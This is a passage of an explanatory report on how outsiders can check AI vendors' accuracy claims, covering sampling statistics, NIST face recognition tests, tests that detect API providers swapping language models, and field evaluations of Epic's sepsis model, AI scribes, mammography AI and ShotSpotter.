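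The better-known formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable for scores near 100%. For a system that makes no errors on 50 items, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Wilson's formula gives 93% to 100%, so a perfect score on a test this small only weakly supports a claim of 98%.

A test of 300 emails can also miss a real shortfall. The interval excludes the claimed 98% only if the software makes at least 11 errors. Software that is 96% accurate makes twice as many mistakes as advertised, and it would make 11 or more errors in about two-thirds of such tests. Raising this probability, called the test's power, to nine in ten would take about 700 emails.

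The interval accounts only for chance in which emails were sampled, not for biased samples or wrong labels. It also doesn't show whether the software is worth having, which depends on the alternative. Suppose the retailer's staff sort the same 300 emails by hand and get 36 wrong, ten of which the software also got wrong. The staff then made 26 errors that the software avoided, and the software made 14 that the staff avoided. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The software may well be better than the staff, even though the vendor's claim is false for these emails.

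### Finding the cases a system misses

The retailer may care more about rarer emails, such as those reporting that a product has injured somebody. To measure precision, the auditor only has to label a few hundred of the emails that the software flagged. Recall also depends on the injury reports that the software missed, which are scattered among all the other emails. If one email in 1,000 reports an injury, the auditor must label about 100,000 random emails to find 100 reports. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 800 hours' work for one person. If the software had flagged 90 of those 100 reports, the interval for its recall would still run from 83% to 94%.

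Stratified sampling reduces the work. The auditor divides the emails into bands by the software's own score and labels a larger share of the bands where injury reports are likely. Each labeled email then counts for as many emails as it represents. The table shows an invented example with a million emails:

| Software's score | Emails | Labeled | Weight | Injury reports found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
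| High (flagged) | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 225 | 900 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 1,800 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Low | 980,000 | 9,800 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

From 12,100 labels, the auditor estimates recall at 900 / 980, or 92%. Without the sampling weights, the auditor would divide 225 by 233 and report 97%, which is too high because the sample contains far too many flagged emails.

The estimate is most vulnerable to error in the low band. A single injury report found in that sample would represent 100 missed ones and reduce the estimate to 83%. Even if the sample of 9,800 emails contains none, the band could contain up to about 300 at 95% confidence, which would put recall at 70%. An auditor should therefore put most of the labeling effort into this band and report the interval along with the estimate. If customers can't see a product's scores, as is often the case, the auditor can form the bands with a keyword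 search or another classifier, although worse bands save less labeling.

Labeling errors distort measured recall far more when real cases are rare. Suppose a labeler recognizes every real injury report but also wrongly marks one in 200 of the other emails. If 100,000 random emails included 100 real reports, the labeler would mark those and about 500 others. Software that caught 90 of the real reports and ignored the false ones would appear to have a recall of 15% instead of 90%. A second person should therefore recheck every supposed miss before it counts against the vendor.

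### Choosing a design

The email test is a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers usually have this kind of access, while a company's own teams can inspect everything and regulators fall somewhere in between. Outsiders can also use several other audit designs to answer different questions.

| Design | Access needed | Cost | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
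|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box audit through an interface | Permission to send inputs | Low | Error rates on the auditor's own cases | Error rates on customers' cases, if they differ |
| Test accounts | Accounts that imitate users | Low to moderate | Whether the system treats accounts differently because of one trait | How often real users have the same experience |
| Data donated by users | Volunteers and their records | Moderate | What the system really showed or told those people | Rates for all users, since volunteers are unusual |
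| Outcome records under public-records law | A public body that uses the system and keeps records | Low fees, long waits | How many alerts were right in actual use | Recall, if nobody recorded the misses |
| External validation | The finished system and labeled cases from elsewhere | Moderate to high | Whether accuracy holds in new places or periods | What users do with the outputs |
| Silent trial | A live feed at the customer's site | High | Accuracy on current cases and equipment | Whether acting on the outputs helps |
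| Randomized trial | Control over who gets the system | Highest | Whether using the system changes results | Whether other sites would see the same effect |
| Government laboratory | Software that vendors submit | Often free to vendors, high for the state | Comparable error rates on hidden data | Results with a customer's equipment, settings and staff |

The wording of a vendor's claim should determine how an outsider tests it. A black-box audit can refute a claim that software is "98% accurate", but a promise of "fewer lost complaints" is about results, which depend on the staff as well as the software. Testing that promise requires comparing stores or teams that use the software with others that don't, and assigning the software at random makes the comparison fair.

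When a system is already in use, acting on its alerts can change the outcomes in the records. If a hospital's software warns of an infection and doctors prevent it with antibiotics, the records will show a false alarm. In a silent trial nobody sees the warning, so the auditor can score it against what happened under ordinary care.

Public records can show how a system performs in practice, with its actual users and their workarounds, but only if someone checked the results and recorded them, as the Roseville police did.

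For some products, the right answer arrives late or never. A lender learns only years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore argue that an audit should continuously monitor the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, and should allow for missing and delayed answers. Their method is still a proposal for research, and it requires a limit written in measurable terms.

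### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known laboratory program of this kind. It covers one-to-one verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, and one-to-many searches, in which software looks for a face in a large collection. NIST long called the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST web page since updated, now lists one branch for recognition and another for analysis, such as detecting manipulated photographs.

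Developers send NIST their finished face recognition software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs in its laboratory as at the developer's. It then measures speed, runs the full evaluation, and publishes error rates for whole datasets, population groups and types of image. NIST reissues the report whenever a new algorithm completes the evaluation, so readers can compare it with the others.

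Several rules make cheating difficult. Developers never see the test photographs, and NIST supplies no training images. The software may not learn from the photographs during the test, because customers normally use such products as shipped. If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports. Developers can submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST called hidden data "the gold standard" because it reduces the opportunities to cheat.

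The main dataset in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, a scale few private auditors could match. This size matters because a false match between two strangers can be extremely rare, and measuring a rate of one in a million takes many millions of comparisons.

NIST now also requires new participants to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification before they can enter the one-to-many test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This should save computing time, but published results for newcomers will no longer include the weakest products.

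A good NIST result is strong evidence about an algorithm but weaker evidence about a product, because NIST does not test the customer's cameras, the threshold the customer sets or the officer who looks at the match. A vendor may also sell a different version from the one it submitted, and versions can differ greatly. Slides by Grother show two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly and two from 2014 failed to match. According to the same slides, the benchmarks are not a certification, so "NIST-tested" in an advertisement means only that NIST ran the software.

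Rankings also depend on the task. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of age-estimation algorithms changes with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold. A shop checking whether customers are over 18 should use the results for that threshold rather than the overall ranking.

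### Is the interface still serving the advertised model?

All these designs assume that the tested system is the one customers get. This is hard to confirm for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, when customers use it through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider could switch to a cheaper model while still charging for the advertised one, or save money through quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

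The auditor has to compare two distributions of replies rather than two single replies, because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. A language model builds its reply from tokens, short pieces of text that it usually picks at random according to probabilities it has calculated.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used test for this. The auditor sends about 25 prompts, ten times each on average, both to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic is

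*D* = (average match within the copy's replies) + (average match within the provider's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two).

If both sources run the same model, replies match as well across the two sources as within them, and *D* is close to zero. If replies match at 12 positions on average within each source but at only 9 across them, *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random piles, recalculate *D*, and repeat many times. A real *D* larger than nearly all the shuffled ones means the two sources' reply distributions differ.

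In simulations that compared tokens, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, in summer 2024. All served Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity, but none from Azure, Deepinfra or Together.ai. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

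A flagged endpoint differs from the reference copy, but it is not necessarily worse, nor is the vendor necessarily dishonest. A faulty setting or a hidden watermark in the text could also trigger the test. On coding problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). Some differences, though, were comparable to replacing the model with a completely different one.

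Honest providers cause a further difficulty, because they choose different settings and often add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. It targets a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply is for that model:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²),

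where *s* is the surprise at each token (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H* is the surprise the model would expect there, and *σ*² is the variance. An unusual setting tends to move the scores of all the replies together. The auditor cancels this shift by adjusting one parameter, the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores balance out around zero. Replies from a substitute model tend to remain far out. The auditor counts those with *z* above 3 and compares the count with the highest that 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce.

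On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate was never above 7%. When a substitute supplied a tenth of the replies to 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents in total, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. For one substitute, an older version of the same model on its developer's own platform, the results depended on how the auditor sent the requests. When it supplied a quarter of the replies, the test detected it 78% of the time with fixed settings and short replies, but only 7% of the time with the provider's default settings and longer replies. Gao and colleagues' test had no power in the main comparison, but TokenRhythm had adapted it and set its threshold high enough to tolerate the variation found in honest endpoints. In addition, only 20 of the 200 replies came from the substitute.

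If few providers cheat, many flags could be false. Suppose 5 of 100 providers cheat, and the test catches 70% of them but wrongly flags honest providers at the highest rate TokenRhythm measured. An auditor would flag three or four cheats and six or seven honest providers. A flag therefore justifies further tests but not a public accusation.

Both tests as described need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't run when the weights are secret. But outsiders can still compare a reseller's API with the official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 17 services that 187 research papers had used. The study examined 24 endpoints from three of these services with fingerprinting, which sends specially designed prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints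 failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a gap in accuracy shows that the reseller's service is not equivalent to the official one, whatever the reason. A fingerprint that matches another model supports the suspicion of a swap, but it is probabilistic and cannot show what the seller intended. The results also cannot be extended to the other 14 services.

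An endpoint that passes today could change tomorrow, and repeating these tests every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to detect changes, using the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities in successive 24-hour periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for running Gao and colleagues' test every hour.

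Frequent testing produces many false alarms. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They tracked 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in the 19 endpoints they followed at OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so it works best as a cheap way for an auditor to decide when to run a fuller test.

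Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter which token is more likely. The test costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method, but the auditor may need to find new prompts after the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for all models. Its statistics remain valid however often the auditor checks the results.

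A dishonest provider could try to recognize the test and answer it with the real model. A test that sends a single "x" every hour is easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests. Providers can also obstruct tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

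Hardware could provide stronger proof than statistical tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which program is running. A customer could then check the certificate instead of collecting hundreds of replies. But the provider would have to install and pay for the system, and a provider that was secretly substituting models would have no reason to agree.

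## What independent tests found in medicine

Hospitals can check some vendors' claims better than most customers can, because they record what happened to each patient after the software made its prediction. Several have checked the claims made for a widely used sepsis warning system. Others have run randomized trials of AI note-taking and of AI for reading mammograms.

### The Epic sepsis model

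Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, staff get an alert. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so an alert is most useful if it comes before a doctor has noticed the sepsis.

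By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's internal documents and its joint studies with customers reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and random guessing scores 0.5.

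The first independent test appeared that year, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains how it came to a different figure. The researchers used the records of 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the counts were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
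| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Recall was therefore 33% and precision 12%, so staff would have to examine eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model was correct for 80% of all stays, but a model that never sent an alert would have been correct for 93%. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

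Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Identifying those patients is a real benefit, but the argument about the threshold is weak. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, the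 study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases.

### Scores before and after doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to the same hospital with 77,582 stays. They wanted to know whether the model warned doctors or merely picked up their suspicions from the record. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis, and scored the model over three periods:

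| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, even after sepsis had begun | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign that a clinician suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last period, the model's alerts were about as precise as alerts sent to patients at random. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so about 4.9% of random alerts would have been correct.

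The model used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of data leakage. Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, since the record also contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than the Epic model's did.

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, wrongly reported the AUROC of 0.87 to mean that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. In the article, Epic responded by citing studies in which hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

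Deaths and treatment delays matter more to patients than an AUROC, but the evidence that the alerts reduced deaths by 44% is poor. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trace the figure to a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more watchful for sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would fall even without better treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in how soon patients received antibiotics.

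### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it uses Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and failing organs. Three groups published tests of it in 2026. The largest was *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used scores from a silent period at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. The precision figures below are for thresholds at which the model caught about 60% of sepsis cases.

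| Test | Visits | Setup | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | In use, tuned to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 in nine hospitals | Silent, trained locally | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 in three hospitals | Silent, not tuned | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This time, the independent tests supported Epic's figures. Epic had told Wong and colleagues in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Dutta and colleagues quote Epic's figures as an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and a precision of 14% to 20%. Wong and colleagues also ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the new version performed better at every site and threshold. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders. Dutta and colleagues found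 that performance fell little when they counted only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, although for Sepsis-3 the AUROC dropped to 0.75 before the first lactate test.

Even so, roughly three-quarters or more of the alerts were false, and some of the AUROCs were inflated by easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and most of them were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

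Tests usually judge the model on each patient's highest score, which adds to the problem because staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy when staff get too many, reduced the AUROC to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later warnings. The other two teams also scored individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions covering the next four to 12 hours. They had adapted the model to their own patients, which may explain part of the difference.

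Recall also depends on which patients a study excludes. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would reduce recall there from 60% to about 42%, though any model would have had little time to flag them.

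An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. In Wong and colleagues' test, correct alerts typically came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, depending on the site. But *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* found that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that point. An alert two hours before the criteria were met could therefore come after a good doctor would have acted. In practice, the alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians at the four sites placed their first order. None of the three tests measured whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

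### AI note-taking

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the medical record, and the doctor then corrects the draft. Vendors promise less paperwork and burnout. Hospitals adopted the tools before anyone had published a randomized trial. *Beyond human ears* mentions one health system where over 7,000 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months.

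Early estimates of the time saved by AI scribes were often large. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians in simulated appointments spent 69.1% less time on notes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a 28.8% reduction among 19 clinicians who chose to use the tool in more than 60% of their visits. The same review shows why a comparison group matters. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among 3,442 physicians who used a scribe, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among colleagues without one, so the scribe users saved about 12 seconds more per note.

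The first randomized trial to appear was *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a competing product, Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Physicians with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those with DAX showed no significant change, but the trial could have missed a small reduction, so it does not establish that Nabla is faster than DAX. Nabla's maker announced the result under the title *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), which is accurate for its own product. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* includes the caveat that the trial was short and limited to one medical center.

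A trial at the University of Wisconsin gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves, in random order, and used those still waiting as the comparison. Clinicians with the scribe spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also reported less exhaustion, but their gain in professional fulfillment was not significant. The university bought the software as an ordinary customer and took no money from its maker, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

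Larger comparisons without random assignment also suggest modest time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes one with more than 1,800 users and 6,770 controls. Rebecca Mishuris, one of its researchers, thought the time saved was too small to fully explain changes in burnout. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both scribes in the UCLA trial improved well-being scores, though only one clearly saved time. Typing less during a visit may itself be a relief. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who expect a tool to help may report feeling better, a bias that affects logged time less.

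Human scribes are another possible comparison. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe program in two emergency departments that reduced documentation time by 36%. That is far more than either product did at UCLA, but the settings are too different for a direct comparison.

There is less evidence on whether the notes are correct. The main outcome was time in the UCLA study and well-being in the Wisconsin study, for which Consultant360 reports no loss of note quality. Systematic reviews have found that AI notes can leave things out or include things nobody said, but listing these errors does not show how often they occur. Measuring the error rate requires comparing notes with recordings, and many notes are needed if errors are rare. One serious error per 1,000 notes would mean 2,500 over 2.5 million visits. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower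 than that, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors. Few buyers could do this, so it is hard for them to challenge a very low advertised error rate, like the one behind Texas's case against Pieces Technologies.

### Mammograms in Sweden

AI for reading mammograms has done better in testing. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening image. A trial called MASAI tested whether AI could take over some of that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,915 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software sorted images by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancer.

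The trial also followed the women after screening to count interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports the recall and false positive figures below, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the interval cancer rates.

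| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recall at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (about 82 cases against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than a fixed margin, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

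The gain in recall should also be interpreted with caution. Based on the percentages, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and about 260 without it, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, so the next screening would probably have caught many of the extra ones. Others may never have caused harm, but finding them still raises recall. The interval cancers in the AI group less often had unfavorable characteristics, which suggests that at least some of the earlier detections mattered.

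AI also reduced the radiologists' screen reading by 44%, according to interim results published in 2023 and cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A hospital where only one radiologist reads each image should not expect the same reduction. Gommers and colleagues report that the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centers and the Swedish government funded the trial.

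### Why the results differed

| Product | Evidence before wide use | Who ran the later tests | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model, first version | Epic's own tests, some with customers | A customer hospital | Sepsis, judged from records | Well below Epic's figures |
| Epic model, second version | Epic's tests at three health systems | Customer hospitals | Sepsis, judged from records | Matched Epic's figures, but most alerts were false |
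| AI scribes | Mostly small studies without random assignment | Customer hospitals | Time in notes, clinicians' well-being | Smaller savings than in early studies |
| AI for mammograms | Earlier studies that suggested a benefit | Publicly funded researchers | Interval cancers | No worse, with more cancers found at screening |

The mammography trial had the best ground truth, because a missed tumor that grows will usually show itself within a year or two, regardless of what the radiologist or the software concluded. Sepsis predictions are harder to score, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their sepsis group therefore leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. If the model correctly warned about such a patient, the warning would count as a false alarm. Reviewing charts by hand could correct some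 of these errors, but 200,000 visits are too many to review.

The Swedish researchers also compared AI with what the clinics were already doing. But the tests of the second Epic model compared its scores with patients' records, so they cannot show whether wards with the alerts treat sepsis sooner than wards without them. Hospitals could find out by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen wards.

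Randomized trials are slow, however. The Swedish trial stopped enrolling women in 2022, and its full results appeared in 2026, by which time a vendor may have replaced the software. Dutta and colleagues collected the data for their silent trial in less than six months. A hospital could reasonably run a silent trial for every new version and save randomized trials for products that many hospitals are likely to buy.

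Published results can also take years to change what hospitals use. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had the second version of Epic's model, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

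## What field checks found in policing and security screening

Police forces usually have less evidence to check a product against than hospitals do. When sensors pick up a bang on a street corner, for example, the cause may leave no trace. Disputes over some police products are therefore as much about what actually happened as about the software.

### How ShotSpotter arrived at 97%

ShotSpotter, a product of the California company SoundThinking, listens for gunfire through microphones spread across a neighborhood. Software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and works out where the rest came from. An employee then plays the recording, looks at the waveform and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. Any accuracy figure therefore reflects both the software and the employee.

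SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* reports 97% aggregate accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with a "customer-reported false positive rate of less than 0.5%". The second figure appears to be the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless sounds that triggered alerts, so it corresponds to a precision above 99.5%.

The company hired the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check these numbers. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy rate of 97.63% for 2022, when ShotSpotter sent 270,367 alerts, and put false alerts at 0.36%. An error could be a false alert, a missed shot, a shot that ShotSpotter detected but dismissed, or a location more than 25 meters off. Errors counted only if a police force reported them and ShotSpotter agreed. Every other alert counted as correct. Edgeworth checked the company's records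 and arithmetic but did not compare any alerts with what had happened on the street.

In *Research Findings*, critics at End Police Surveillance call the figure "just a tally of customer complaints", and judging by the published method, that is fair. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis that a forensic method needs.

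Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) checked whether under-reporting by some customers affected its results. Leaving out the tenth of customers who reported least lowered measured accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 96.65% in the worst year. This check addresses under-reporting by a few customers, but not by nearly all of them. If police forces everywhere reported only one false alert in ten, the true share of false alerts would be 3.6% instead of 0.36%, and the check would produce much the same result.

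### The New York audit

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) covers alerts from 2022 and 2023. The city's contract required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

In this calculation, a false negative is a real shooting that ShotSpotter detected but dismissed. False alerts raise the company's score because they count as published alerts. In January 2022, ShotSpotter published 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, so its score was 102 / (102 + 18 + 2), or 84%. Another hundred false alerts would have raised the score to 202 / 222, or 91%, enough to meet the target.

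In 2022, ShotSpotter missed the target in Manhattan in eight of the 12 months but met it in the other boroughs all year. The company blamed noise and dense buildings in Harlem and moved or replaced sensors there. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs were above 90%.

The auditors also looked at what officers found when they arrived. They counted a shooting as confirmed if there was physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting it. Over eight sampled months, between 8% and 20% of alerts met that standard. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and classed 122 as confirmed, 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and 771 as unconfirmed. They spent about 427 hours on the last two groups.

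The 47 unfounded alerts alone are 5% of the total, around 14 times the share of false alerts that Edgeworth reported across all customers. One month in one city may be unusual, but we would also expect this gap if officers seldom report false alerts to the company.

SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because it ignored how quickly police learn of gunfire and the lives this saves. The auditors had compared response times, however. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a smaller advantage than the five minutes public data had suggested. The police department objected that the comparison leaves out the time people take to call. This objection is reasonable, and 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no 911 call at all.

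### When officers find nothing

Most of the disagreement is about the 771 unconfirmed alerts. What they are taken to be changes the result for June 2023 almost completely:

| Assumption about the 771 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All were gunfire | 47 (5%) | 95% |
| They divide in the same way as the alerts officers could classify | about 261 (28%) | 72% |
| None was gunfire | 818 (87%) | 13% |

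SoundThinking favors something close to the top row. Its *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* argues that shooters leave the scene and often pick up their shell casings, so a lack of evidence does not show that the alert was false. The New York police add that detectives may confirm a shooting later, although the department does not track this. Critics who call every unconfirmed alert unfounded use the bottom row. The middle row is only a compromise, because proving that a noise was a firecracker can be as hard as proving that it was a gun.

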